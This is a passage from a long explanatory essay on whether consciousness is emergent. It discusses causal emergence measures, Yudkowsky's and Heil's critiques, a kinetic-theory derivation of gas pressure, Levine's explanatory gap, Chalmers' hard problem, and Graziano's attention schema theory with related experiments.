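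Comolatti and Hoel suggest that causal emergence might explain why consciousness occurs at one scale in the brain and not another, such as in groups of cells rather than single cells or molecules. Their idea draws on integrated information theory, which needs further assumptions to connect such measures with experience. The four-state system also shows causal emergence, but nobody thinks it is conscious.

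### Emergence in brain recordings

Effective information is awkward to apply to a brain, because nobody can put a brain into every possible state equally often. In 2020 Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed a way to look for emergence in ordinary recordings. They ask whether some feature of the whole system predicts its future in a way that no part does alone.

Suppose two lamps change every second according to one rule. If they match now, they will both be on or both be off next, at random. If they differ now, exactly one will be on next, and chance decides which. Someone who watches only one lamp learns nothing about whether the two will match next, but someone who checks whether they match now can predict it with certainty. Matching therefore carries 1 bit of information about its own future, and each lamp alone carries none. One of the group's tests subtracts the information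 the parts carry about the future from the information the whole carries. Here the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, which counts as emergence.

In larger systems several parts may carry the same information, and the subtraction then counts it more than once. A positive result is therefore enough to show emergence, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. Rosas and colleagues use a fuller method called information decomposition, which separates what each part predicts alone, what several parts predict redundantly, and what they predict only together. Emergence in their sense comes from this last kind of information.

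They also distinguish two forms of it. In downward causation, a feature of the whole helps to predict what a single part will do. In causal decoupling, it helps to predict only the future of the whole. The lamps are an example of decoupling, since knowing that they match doesn't help anyone predict whether the left one will be on. "Downward causation" means much less here than it did to Sperry. Matching doesn't act on either lamp, and anyone who looks at both lamps and knows the rule can predict everything that is predictable.

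Andrea Luppi, working with Rosas, Mediano and others, later applied the approach to functional MRI scans, which track changes in blood oxygen across the brain. They compared healthy volunteers with patients who had lasting disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury, and found less emergence in the patients' brain activity. Using a computer model, they traced the drop to damaged connections between brain regions.

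This result and the evidence from the complexity index, in which doctors stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, both suggest that a damaged brain loses activity that its regions produce jointly. But an injured brain differs from a healthy one in many ways besides consciousness. The parts in such a study are also whole brain regions, each containing millions of cells, so a property can be emergent relative to regions even if a neuroscientist could determine it from a small group of cells within one of them. And since two lamps pass the test, a positive result could show at most that consciousness goes along with this kind of emergence.

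### A shorter description that still works

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to calling any sudden jump in a language model's test scores "emergent". They argue that a claim of emergence requires a small number of large-scale variables that can replace the detailed description of a system and still predict what it will do.

Their example is a fluid. A physicist could in principle follow the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and it predicts the flow without mentioning molecules. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs that such a replacement is available and expect a case of emergence to show at least some of them:

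- Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- The system changes abruptly, as when water freezes.
- The system itself uses a compressed representation.
- It acquires a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities.
- What it learned for one task helps it with others.

The standard is stricter than saying that a whole has a property its parts lack, but it doesn't require surprise or an extra law of nature. For consciousness, it would require a few variables, calculated from brain activity, that predict what a person will experience, report or do next without reference to individual cells. The complexity index is a useful single number that summarises how the cortex responds to a pulse, but it doesn't meet the standard because it doesn't predict how the brain's state will develop. Nobody has yet written down a theory like fluid dynamics for the conscious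 brain, though researchers who think consciousness is weakly emergent have a reason to look for one.

### What a neuroscientist usually means

When neuroscientists call consciousness an emergent property of the brain, they usually mean it in the weak sense. Chalmers says this sense is more common in scientific discussion, and Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, agrees that scientists tend to talk about what is novel or hard to predict, not about additions to what exists. These neuroscientists probably believe that consciousness depends entirely on brain activity and that fully understanding that activity would explain it. They would probably be surprised to hear that they had committed themselves to new fundamental laws of nature, which Chalmers thinks consciousness requires.

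Calling consciousness emergent doesn't commit a researcher to much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes an emergent thing as dependent on its parts but also in some way autonomous from them. Almost everyone who studies the brain accepts that consciousness depends on the brain's parts. The autonomy can be as slight as having a property that no part has, and Chalmers remarks that by this standard filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties.

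Someone who believes that pain is just a kind of nerve activity can still call it emergent in the weak sense, as physicists do with the temperature of a gas, which is just the average energy of its molecules. Calling pain emergent therefore doesn't distinguish her view from that of colleagues who say they reject emergence. She would also have to say whether she thinks anyone could deduce how experience feels from the facts about the brain.

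She can also make one kind of prediction confidently without taking a view on this. Kim distinguished between predicting a property from past cases and predicting it from theory. An anaesthetist does the first every day, because she knows from experience which doses remove consciousness and when it will return. Broad's archangel, after smelling ammonia once, could likewise have predicted its smell from then on. To predict consciousness from theory, the anaesthetist would have to look at a brain or machine unlike any that had ever reported an experience, and work out from its organisation whether it was conscious.

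## Does emergence explain anything without a mechanism?

Learning that consciousness is emergent would not help the anaesthetist judge an unfamiliar kind of brain. In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued that the word helps nobody. High-level behaviour is usually said to "emerge" from the interaction of many simpler elements, and he says that, taken literally, this is true of everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash an emergent phenomenon would therefore be correct, but about as helpful as saying that it is not a quark.

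Yudkowsky complains that people say "intelligence is emergent" as if that explained intelligence. He argues that someone who accepts this can't make any new predictions about minds and has no model whose parts she could adjust. Intelligence is as mysterious to her as before, although she may feel her curiosity is satisfied. He suggests deleting "emergent" from such sentences, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether they lose anything. By his test, "intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" is no more informative than "intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing".

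He compares emergence with vital force, which the physicist Lord Kelvin took seriously. Kelvin thought animals could directly steer moving particles inside their bodies. He also believed biologists were returning to a vital principle beyond physics and chemistry. Nobody could ever use vital force to calculate how fast a wound would heal.

Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence" but not the verb "emerges." He accepts the claim that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics, because it names a specific, testable model.

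In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* (2025), the philosopher John Heil makes a related case by comparing emergence with causation. Philosophers who disagree about what causation is still share plain examples of it, such as a brick breaking a window, but those who disagree about emergence seem to be describing entirely different things. The magazine's introduction to the essay accuses believers in emergence of "mistaking gaps in explanation for gaps in reality". Broad came close to this mistake with silver chloride, just before quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonds.

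The essay's subtitle lists consciousness among the things that are not emergent, but Heil leaves consciousness out of the discussion, saying that it raises questions of its own and would be a distraction. His earlier paper, *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023), attacks one philosopher's account of emergence and finds the ideas behind the doctrine "largely lacking in merit". Both works give reasons to distrust the word "emergence", but showing that experience has an ordinary explanation would take a separate argument.

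### From molecules to pressure

The pressure of a gas is emergent in the weak sense, since a single molecule has no pressure. Calling it emergent doesn't tell us how to raise it, but physicists can derive it from the motion of the molecules. The derivation starts with a cubic box with sides of length L, containing N molecules of mass m that fly about and bounce off the walls.

1. A molecule that hits the right-hand wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ.
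2. It crosses the box and returns before it hits that wall again, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ.
3. Dividing the change in momentum by the time gives the average force on the wall, mvₓ²/L.
4. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure: P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V. Here V is the volume of the box, and the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules.
5. Molecules move equally in all three directions, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average squared speed. Therefore PV = ⅔N × ½m⟨v²⟩, and ½m⟨v²⟩ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule.

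Chemists had already found by measurement that gases obey PV = NkT, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The two equations agree if ½m⟨v²⟩ = 3/2 kT, so the temperature of a gas measures the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this energy is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

A nitrogen molecule with that energy travels at about 520 metres per second. In a one-litre box 10 centimetres wide, it hits any given wall about 1,500 times a second if nothing gets in its way, and pushes on it with an average force of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ newtons. A litre of room air contains about 2.4 × 10²² molecules. Together they push on each wall with about 1,000 newtons, the weight of a 100-kilogram person, which over a wall that size is ordinary atmospheric pressure. Otto Stern tested the predicted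 speeds directly in 1920, when he measured the speeds of silver atoms in a beam and found roughly what the theory predicted.

The derivation shows when pressure appears. A single molecule in a box hits the wall only occasionally, and a gauge would give a steady reading only if the hits came too fast for it to register separately. The derivation also shows how much pressure to expect. If you squeeze the gas into half the volume, the molecules hit each square centimetre of wall twice as often, and the pressure doubles.

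It also shows what would change the result. If you replace the nitrogen with the same number of helium atoms at the same temperature, the pressure stays the same. But helium atoms are lighter and move about 2.6 times as fast, so they leak out of a tiny hole about 2.6 times as fast. You couldn't work this out from PV = NkT, which doesn't include mass.

The derivation also shows that the gas law should fail when molecules are packed tightly, because it treats them as points that take up no room. At about a thousand atmospheres, nitrogen does take up roughly twice as much space as the law predicts.

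An account of consciousness as good as this would let an anaesthetist calculate the dose at which experience stops, how much experience remains at half that dose, and what would restore it, even for a drug nobody had ever taken.

### What the label can do

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, an essay posted on the same forum as Yudkowsky's, compares "emergent" with "recursive". Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, separating the rest into smaller and larger items, and then sorting each group in the same way. Programmers call it recursive because it uses itself. If you know only that quicksort is recursive, you can't write the program, but you can rule out programs that aren't recursive. On this view, calling consciousness emergent likewise rules out the idea that single nerve cells are each slightly conscious. The consciousness of a hive mind whose members were already conscious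 would not count as emergent.

Calling consciousness emergent does rule out some views, including the view that all matter has a trace of experience. But few neuroscientists held that view, so they learn very little when a colleague rejects it. One commenter on the essay pointed out that, by its definition, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of the human brain, because no nerve cell weighs that much. The essay also calls its prediction about single cells testable, which is optimistic because a nerve cell can't report, guess or place a bet.

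Calling consciousness emergent may still affect what people work on. Gillett (2025) writes in *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science* that working scientists have twice in the past century become absorbed in debates over reduction and emergence that they thought mattered directly to their research. A neuroscientist who believes that consciousness depends on how cells interact will probably record from many cells at once instead of looking for one special cell. That is a reasonable hunch about where to look, but she still has to find a mechanism there.

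A more serious reply is that scientists can explain things before they know the mechanism. Robert Boyle announced in 1662 that, at a fixed temperature, the volume of a gas halves when its pressure doubles. If a diver takes a balloon ten metres down, where the pressure is twice that at the surface, she can use Boyle's law to explain why it shrinks to half its volume, without knowing that molecules exist. Physicists began to take the molecular explanation seriously only in the 1850s.

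The examples Yudkowsky approves of support this reply. He accepts that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, but general relativity doesn't contain small parts whose interactions produce gravity. He requires a precise model, and a mechanism is only one kind. So the claim that emergence explains nothing without a mechanism is slightly too strong, since a good law would also be enough.

But people who call consciousness emergent usually don't have a law. Before Boyle found his law, he wrote a book about the "spring of the air", meaning that air pushes back when you squeeze it. "Consciousness emerges from the brain" is closer to that phrase than to the law. Researchers have found a few regularities, such as the fall in the complexity index under deep anaesthesia. These are useful, but nobody has shown that they hold for an octopus, whereas Boyle's law holds for air, helium and natural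 gas.

Defenders of emergence also complain that Yudkowsky attacked careless uses of the word and ignored careful ones. *Emergence Spirals* grants that people use it vaguely and suggests measurable criteria instead. Bedau had already supplied such criteria, as had Rosas and colleagues. A system can fail either test, so neither definition fits everything above the level of quarks.

Yudkowsky's complaint is fair, and some people do talk about emergence this way. Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on emergence in 2002, told an interviewer that emergence is "something magical that happens in certain systems". He then talked sensibly about ants following simple rules, so he probably didn't mean real magic. But a listener could easily have felt satisfied without learning how an ant colony finds food.

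The careful definitions make "emergence" a respectable term, but not an explanation. Two lamps that follow a simple rule pass Rosas and colleagues' test for emergence, but it is the rule that explains the lamps' behavior. Similarly, a brain might pass every test of emergence and researchers still wouldn't know how it produces pain. A reader who commented on Heil's essay sensibly said that the word is harmless when it refers to a mechanism but bad science when it replaces one.

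### Would a mechanism explain why pain hurts?

Levine (1983) argues in *Materialism and Qualia* that even an account of the brain as good as the kinetic theory of gases would leave something out. He compares "heat is the motion of molecules" with "pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and here they stand in for whatever the full account turns out to be.

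Before anyone knew about molecules, people understood heat by what it does, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand. Physics explains how moving molecules do all of these things. According to Levine, that explanation leaves nothing about heat to be understood.

When a nail breaks the skin, C-fibres fire and the foot jerks back. This explains how pain warns us of damage and makes us avoid it. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing about C-fibres seems to fit that feeling better than another feeling, or none. Levine calls this the explanatory gap. He sees the same gap in colour vision. Seeing the red of a ripe apple and seeing the green of a cucumber involve different physical processes, but we can just as easily imagine the experiences swapped while the processes stay the same.

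Levine reworked an argument by Kripke, who concluded from similar intuitions that pain is not a brain process. Levine thought this went too far, because something can seem possible to us without being possible. He concluded that pain may well be a brain process but that we don't understand how it could be. In the terms of the introduction to Heil's essay, he found a gap in explanation but didn't infer one in reality.

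Levine considers whether the link between C-fibres and pain might be a brute fact, meaning one with no explanation. Physicists can't derive the strength of gravity, G, from anything deeper, but they can still explain why a stone falls, and Levine is willing to accept G as a brute fact. He finds it odd that another brute fact should appear only in large, highly organised things such as brains, when everything else about them follows from the physics of their parts.

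The gap also makes it hard to tell which other creatures feel pain. Levine imagines aliens with hydraulic nervous systems, who wince and complain as we do but have valves where we have C-fibres. They feel pain if pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of valves, but not if it is the firing of C-fibres alone. Levine can't think of any evidence that would favour one hypothesis over the other, and Papineau later reached a similar impasse about lobsters.

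Chalmers (1995) named the hard problem of consciousness in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, where he contrasts it with what he calls the easy problems. These include explaining how people tell stimuli apart, direct their attention, report their own mental states, and fall asleep and wake. They are easy only by comparison, and he guesses that they will take a century or two. Researchers can solve each one by finding the mechanism the brain uses to do it. The hard problem is to explain why any of this activity comes with experience.

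Chalmers illustrates the difference with genes, as Kim later did. Someone who accepts the biologists' account of DNA but complains that it doesn't explain how DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". Suppose instead that someone accepts a full account of how the brain distinguishes and reports colours, and asks why seeing them feels like anything. Chalmers thinks she hasn't misunderstood anything and her question is still open.

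The gas is a less encouraging example than it looks, because people first knew heat as a feeling, and the kinetic theory doesn't explain that feeling. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his 1997 reply to critics, Chalmers says that physicists quite reasonably left it for later. Consciousness researchers can't do the same, because the feeling is part of phenomenal consciousness, which is what they want to explain.

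Some researchers think that Chalmers looked at the wrong functions. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) builds on the neuropsychologist Mark Solms's case that consciousness is fundamentally a matter of feelings such as hunger and fear, and that perception and thought come later. It argues that explaining the right emotional function would automatically explain experience. The idea has some appeal, since an unfelt feeling sounds like a contradiction, but Levine had already raised his question about pain, which is a feeling with a function. He granted that C-fibres could explain how pain protects the body, and still asked why it hurts. The paper calls its assumption controversial and says that its main argument doesn't depend on it.

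### Can science reach experience at all?

Several papers from 2026 argue that finding more mechanisms will never close the gap. In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) start from the undisputed cases of emergence. Wetness is the collective behaviour of many water molecules, and life is a complex process that sustains itself. Both consist of structure, function or behaviour, which anyone can observe from outside. Bekkers and Ciaunica think experience is none of these, so weak emergence can't produce it. Strong emergence would let experience simply switch on when matter becomes complex enough, which they call the description of a miracle.

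They also compare a computer model of the brain to a simulated rainstorm, which may predict every drop without getting anything wet. This is a fair point against the idea that simulating a brain would be enough to create experience. It's a poor argument about explanation, because a theory of pain doesn't have to cause pain, just as the equations meteorologists use to explain why a real storm soaks people don't make anything wet.

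The remaining premise is that experience is more than structure, function and behaviour. Levine and Chalmers give reasons to accept it, but people who think pain is just a brain process will reject it. Bekkers and Ciaunica believe that experience is fundamental and that matter is how it appears from outside. On this view, matter doesn't produce minds, so there is no need to explain how it does. But they don't offer a mechanism either, and they acknowledge that they still have to explain how separate living subjects form.

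Love (2026) argues in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* that the hard problem is a "category error" and that no better instrument will solve it. Scientists try to establish facts that anyone could check from any point of view. For example, an alien could calculate the same path for an asteroid as we do. Experience, however, exists only from the point of view of whoever has it, so Love's argument applies to every scientific theory. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) similarly argues that an objective explanation seems unable to account for a subjective fact.

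Love proposes testing claims about consciousness by replacing the word with "the meaning of life" and seeing whether the result is absurd. A formula for the amount of consciousness in a brain then becomes a formula for the amount of meaning of life. But Love thinks scientists should keep studying the brain activity that accompanies consciousness and its breakdown under anaesthesia, much as they can survey people about what makes their lives meaningful.

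It's hard to hold both positions. If researchers can find the dose of propofol at which experience breaks down, they can learn about a first-person matter from evidence anyone can check. Love could reply that they have learned only about reports and behaviour. But then anaesthesia research can't establish whether a patient will feel her surgery, and most anaesthetists think they know more than that. The comparison with the meaning of life also fails here, since no known drug reliably removes and restores the meaning of life.

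Love's argument works better against attempts to explain experience than against attempts to detect it. Pain researchers have no brain scan or blood test that can overrule a patient who says she is in pain. Even if they found one that never failed, they could still ask Levine's question.

One could also stop asking for a mechanism. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026), which uses the vocabulary of emergence for an unrelated problem in physics, calls the demand for bottom-up explanation a longstanding habit that logic doesn't require. That is true, and it leaves room for the basic laws linking brains and experience that Chalmers hopes for. But to be justified, such a law would have to predict measurements that people hadn't yet made, as Boyle's did, and experience is difficult to measure.

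### Is the gap in our concepts?

Most physicalists accept that the explanatory gap exists but deny that it shows anything about the world. Chalmers calls this position type-B materialism, and Papineau shares it. Its supporters say that "pain" and "firing C-fibres" are different concepts of the same thing, which is why the two feel unconnected.

If that is right, the question of why C-fibres come with pain is confused, because it treats one thing as two. Similarly, someone who knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens's pen name has no reason to ask why Twain was always in the room when Clemens was.

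This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the gap that pain must be something extra, but it doesn't close the gap. A biographer can use letters and contracts to show that Twain was Clemens, and physicists could conclude that heat is molecular motion because the motion does everything that heat does. If neuroscientists show that C-fibres do everything that pain does, they have still left out how pain feels, and Levine's aliens do the same things with valves. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure* (2026) reports that many philosophers expect any match between brain and experience, however detailed, to still feel like a "brute identity". Its own solution is integrated information theory, which starts from the features of experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have them.

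Other physicalists deny that the hard problem is a separate problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that once researchers have explained everything people do, say and judge about their experiences, nothing remains to be explained, and illusionists agree. Chalmers replies that in informal surveys most people think something remains, even at Tufts, where Dennett taught. The surveys can't settle the question, but they suggest that Dennett needed to argue for his view. Chalmers looked for an argument that didn't assume its conclusion and couldn't find one.

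### Vitalism looked just as solid

Dennett drew an analogy with a vitalist who hears how cells grow, feed and reproduce and then insists that the hard problem of life remains. Biologists would now think the vitalist was confused, so perhaps the hard problem of consciousness will look just as confused one day.

Chalmers answers that real vitalists didn't argue like this. They asked how a merely physical thing could grow, heal or reproduce, and nobody asked why growth and reproduction should come with life. When biologists found mechanisms for these processes, they answered the vitalists' question. Kelvin's remarks fit this account. He thought living things needed a special power to move their particles about, which is a claim about what living things do.

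Paul Churchland compared consciousness to light, imagining a nineteenth-century philosopher who insists that electromagnetic waves can't explain luminosity. Chalmers points out that the philosopher's objection is tempting only because we think of what light looks like, which is a matter of conscious experience. Patricia Churchland's example of heat has the same weakness, because physicists put off explaining how warmth feels.

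Chalmers seems to be right about what vitalists believed. But Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, defends the analogy and thinks it should make us sceptical of Chalmers's argument. The history supports a weaker lesson, that even clever people can badly misjudge what mechanisms can do. Kelvin was one of the leading physicists of his time, and he was wrong about what physics and chemistry could explain in a living body. Someone who finds it obvious that no brain process could explain pain should therefore be a little less confident, even if her question differs from Kelvin's.

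Biologists dropped the idea of a vital force as they explained the separate processes of life, and McGill's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* suggests that the question "What is consciousness?" may fade in the same way. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, call the comparison with life "suggestive rather than decisive", because experience may be something more than the functions that accompany it. They would first build a detailed account of the processes, including those that lead people to say that experience is private and hard to explain, and only then decide what is left over. Chalmers could accept that order, since he estimates that the easy problems will keep researchers busy until at least the end of this century.

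## What does it mean to call consciousness a modelled property?

A complete account of the brain would have to explain why people say their experience is private and hard to describe. One answer is that the brain builds a model of itself, which philosophers call a self-model, and that people who describe their consciousness are reporting what this model contains. The model may simplify or misdescribe the brain.

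Scientists also call something "modelled" when they include it in a theory to explain what they observe. In the 1860s Gregor Mendel explained the proportions of tall and short pea plants by inherited factors that he couldn't see, and biologists later found that the factors were real. The model belonged to Mendel, and the peas had no representation of anything. People who call consciousness a modelled property often don't say whose model they mean.

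### A quantity that scientists infer

Suppose researchers show faint pictures to many volunteers. For each picture, they record how clearly the volunteer says she saw it, how well she remembers it an hour later, and the size of a certain brain response. Clarity and memory have a correlation of 0.72, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The brain response has a correlation of 0.63 with clarity and 0.56 with memory. The researchers suggest that one hidden variable, C, underlies all three measures.

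If the measures have only C in common and each rises linearly with C, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with C. Values of 0.9 for clarity, 0.8 for memory and 0.7 for the brain response reproduce the observed correlations exactly. This match is unremarkable so far, because the researchers chose three values to fit three correlations.

They then ask the volunteers to bet on their answers, and find that bets have a correlation of 0.54 with clarity. The correlation between bets and C must therefore be 0.54/0.9, or 0.6. The researchers can now predict two correlations they haven't checked, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 between bets and memory and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 between bets and the brain response. If both predictions are right, they have a good reason to take C seriously.

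C can still fail when researchers add more measures. Suppose they add the accuracy of forced guesses and how much a picture speeds up a later response. Each correlates at 0.18 with clarity, and so at 0.2 with C, so their correlation with each other should be only 0.04. If it is 0.56, the two measures must share something besides C. The researchers then need a second hidden variable, and they can no longer call C the whole of consciousness without an argument.

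Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, treat forced choices and reports as measuring two kinds of awareness, because blindsight patients keep the first and lose the second. Experimenters can also change the two separately in healthy people. Even if one variable accounted for every measure, it could be the availability of information for report, and more correlations of the same kind wouldn't show that it was felt experience.

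Researchers draw conclusions about awareness even though they can't observe it. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* reports two experiments in which volunteers did one visual task while also rating, on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, how clearly they had seen a natural scene. When the first task was more demanding, the ratings rose more gradually as viewing conditions improved. The paper infers that awareness itself became more graded. That is a reasonable inference, but the ratings would also rise more gradually if volunteers varied from trial to trial in where they drew the boundaries between steps of the scale.

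The inference is much weaker when nobody can report. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical network that estimates whether a system can be conscious from its behaviour, computations and physical organisation. It gave sensible answers for a human and a thermostat. For current AI language models, its estimates ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories the user found plausible and how they read the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues take this range as a sign of how much the assumptions matter. Mendel could check his inference by planting more peas, but no further observation would show which of these estimates was right.

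### Graziano's attention schema

The best-developed theory in which the brain does the modelling comes from the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano. It starts with attention. When you look at an apple on a crowded table, the brain's signals for the apple compete with its signals for everything else. If the apple wins, its signals grow stronger and have more influence on what you decide, do and remember. This is an ordinary physical process that neuroscientists can record.

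The brain also has to control attention, and a simple model makes a complicated thing easier to control. The brain already has such a model of the body, the body schema, which tracks where the limbs are and how they are likely to move. The schema adjusts when the body's outline changes, so women who wore feathered hats learned to avoid knocking the feathers. It leaves out bones and blood vessels, and it can be badly wrong, as when someone still feels an amputated arm.

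Graziano proposes that the brain has a similar model of attention, which he calls the attention schema. The schema represents what attention is doing and what it is likely to lead to, but leaves out neurons and synapses. When this information reaches the parts of the brain responsible for thought and speech, a person looking at an apple describes something, which she calls awareness, that takes hold of the apple and makes it vivid but has no physical parts. Without the schema, she could still say that the apple was red, but would have no basis for saying that she was aware of it.

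Graziano (2022), in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, derives the general approach from two principles. The first is that "information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain". So if you say you have experiences, your brain must contain the information that you do. The second is that the brain's models are never accurate. For example, the visual system represents white light as bright and nearly colourless, although white light is a mixture of many wavelengths. Physicists don't have to explain how the light gets purified. Graziano thinks scientists likewise don't have to explain an intangible feeling just because a model in the brain depicts one.

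The first principle is hard to dispute. You can't say that there is an apple in front of you unless your brain contains information about an apple. But usually there is an apple too, so the need for information about experience doesn't count against the existence of experience.

Most theories of consciousness try to explain how neurons produce a feeling. Graziano (2024) argues in *Illusionism Big and Small* that they also need to explain how the feeling affects neurons, because otherwise nobody could talk about it. People cannot introspect and describe the complex pattern of blood flow in their brains, because no part of the brain turns that pattern into information for thought and speech. Some part of the brain would likewise have to detect a feeling, and biologists have never found such a detector. This adds to Kim's dilemma for anyone who thinks that experience is something more than brain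 activity. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks that pain simply is a kind of nerve activity, since nerve activity affects other nerves.

Graziano also explains how to work out what a model in the brain represents. If a man with his eyes shut says that he has a jointed appendage on his right side and that it is in the air, a scientist can check that something with roughly those features exists and moves when he says it does. Similarly, Graziano looks for something that neurons can detect, that roughly resembles consciousness as people describe it, and that changes when their reports change. Attention fits all three criteria well. Many people counting basketball passes pay little attention to a person in a gorilla suit walking across the court, and they don't notice the person.

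### What happens to attention without awareness?

If awareness is a model that helps to control attention, the two should usually match but sometimes differ, as the body schema and the body do. A stimulus that someone isn't aware of could still attract attention, but the person should be worse at controlling that attention.

Graziano and Webb describe an experiment from 1997 in which a cue on the left of a screen meant that a target would probably appear on the right, and vice versa. People who saw the cue could move their attention to the opposite side. When they were unaware of the cue, it still attracted their attention, but they could not move their attention away, and they did worse on the task.

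Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, tested a more specific prediction. A red ring flashed for 35 milliseconds in one of ten places. Half a second after the ring appeared, a slanted line appeared, and volunteers pressed a key to show which way it leaned. For each volunteer, the line appeared on one particular side of the ring in 70 per cent of trials, on the other side in 15 per cent, and where the ring had been in 15 per cent. The first group, who knew the rule and saw the ring, responded about 7 milliseconds faster when the line appeared where the ring had been, which shows that the ring attracted attention. They were also about 9 milliseconds faster on the likely side than on the unlikely one, which shows that they had learned to shift attention there.

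On Graziano's theory, people need to be aware of the ring to shift attention away from it, but not of the rule. The results fitted the theory. A second group saw the ring but never noticed the rule, and they still showed both effects, of about 14 and 10 milliseconds. In the next experiment the ring was black, like the pattern that followed it, and volunteers didn't realise it was there. It still attracted their attention, but they were less able to use it to shift attention to the likely side.

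The distinction between the ring and the rule supports the theory, because it's easy to imagine the opposite result. But an unnoticed ring probably also produces a weaker signal in the brain, which may be enough to attract attention but not to guide it. Other theories also predict that people make less flexible use of what they don't consciously see. The experiments are good evidence that awareness and the control of attention are connected, and weaker evidence that awareness is a model.

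Brain injuries provide similarly suggestive evidence. Damage around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, especially on the right, can leave people unaware of everything on one side and unable to direct attention there. Graziano points out that nearby areas are active when people judge what someone else is attending to, as he would expect if the brain used related models for itself and others.

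Researchers have also built attention schemas into artificial neural networks. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) extends earlier work on a simulated agent that must track and catch a ball in a noisy environment. The paper found that programmers don't have to build the schema in by hand, and that the schema is most useful when noise is moderate. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) reported preliminary results in which a schema helped several agents coordinate.

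Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell pairs of objects apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also learned to predict their own attention, which gave them an attention schema. Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of one network, scrambled half of them, and trained a second network to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. The second network did better if it had a schema. It also did better if the first network had one, perhaps because learning to predict itself had made the first network more predictable. The gains appeared only in tasks that involved judging or predicting attention, so they didn't come simply from having a more complicated network.

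These results show that a model of attention is useful, as the theory requires. They have little bearing on whether such a model is what people mean by awareness, because we need not suppose that a network that sorts golf balls from garbage trucks is aware of them. Graziano would say that the network lacks the further systems that turn the model into a belief and a claim.

### Dennett, Frankish and Metzinger

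Graziano's approach owes a good deal to Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1988 against qualia, the felt qualities of experience. As Irvine and Sprevak present the argument, Dennett took qualia to be impossible to put into words, private, directly accessible to the person who has them, and independent of anything else, such as that person's reactions. He then tried to show that nothing fits this description.

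In one of Dennett's cases, you disliked strong red wine when you were young and enjoy it now. Your sense organs may have changed so that the wine tastes different, or it may taste the same and you have come to like that taste. He thought you couldn't tell which by introspection, although you should easily be able to if you had direct access to how things taste to you. He also doubted that the taste was something separate from your liking for it and your ability to tell one wine from another.

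Many philosophers replied that by "qualia" they had only ever meant that there is something it is like to taste the wine. Keith Frankish calls these weaker properties "diet qualia", and argues that nobody can say what they are without bringing back the stronger kind.

Frankish's own view, illusionism, is that people do taste wine and feel pain, if this means that their senses put them into states that affect what they think and do. He denies that these states have the special felt quality they appear to have when people introspect. Graziano agrees with most of this but prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion", because "illusion" suggests that the brain is making things up. A caricature depicts something real, though inaccurately, just as a police sketch depicts a real suspect who isn't flat or made of graphite.

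The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applies a similar idea to the self. In his 2003 book *Being No One*, he argues that nobody has ever had a self, in the sense of an inner thing that owns experiences. On his account, the brain builds a model of the whole organism. He calls this model transparent because the organism can't recognise it as a model and takes itself to be what the model depicts. In a 2007 experiment that Metzinger worked on, volunteers wore goggles that showed them their own backs, as if they were standing behind themselves. They felt their backs being stroked while they watched the image being stroked in time. Many felt that the figure in front was their own body. When the experimenters moved them and asked them to return to their original position, they ended up too close to the figure.

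Metzinger and Graziano both think that people mistake a model for reality, but the model Metzinger describes covers the whole organism, while Graziano is mainly concerned with attention. Metzinger doesn't need to deny that the volunteers had experiences. His theory would explain why an experience seems to belong to somebody, but leave open why there was an experience at all.

In *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, one contributor objects that infants seem to have some sense of self before they could have a more complex self-model that includes a life story. Graziano can reply that an attention schema, like a body schema, is automatic and doesn't require a life story. He suspects that many mammals, birds and reptiles have an attention schema.

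### Emergent and modelled at once

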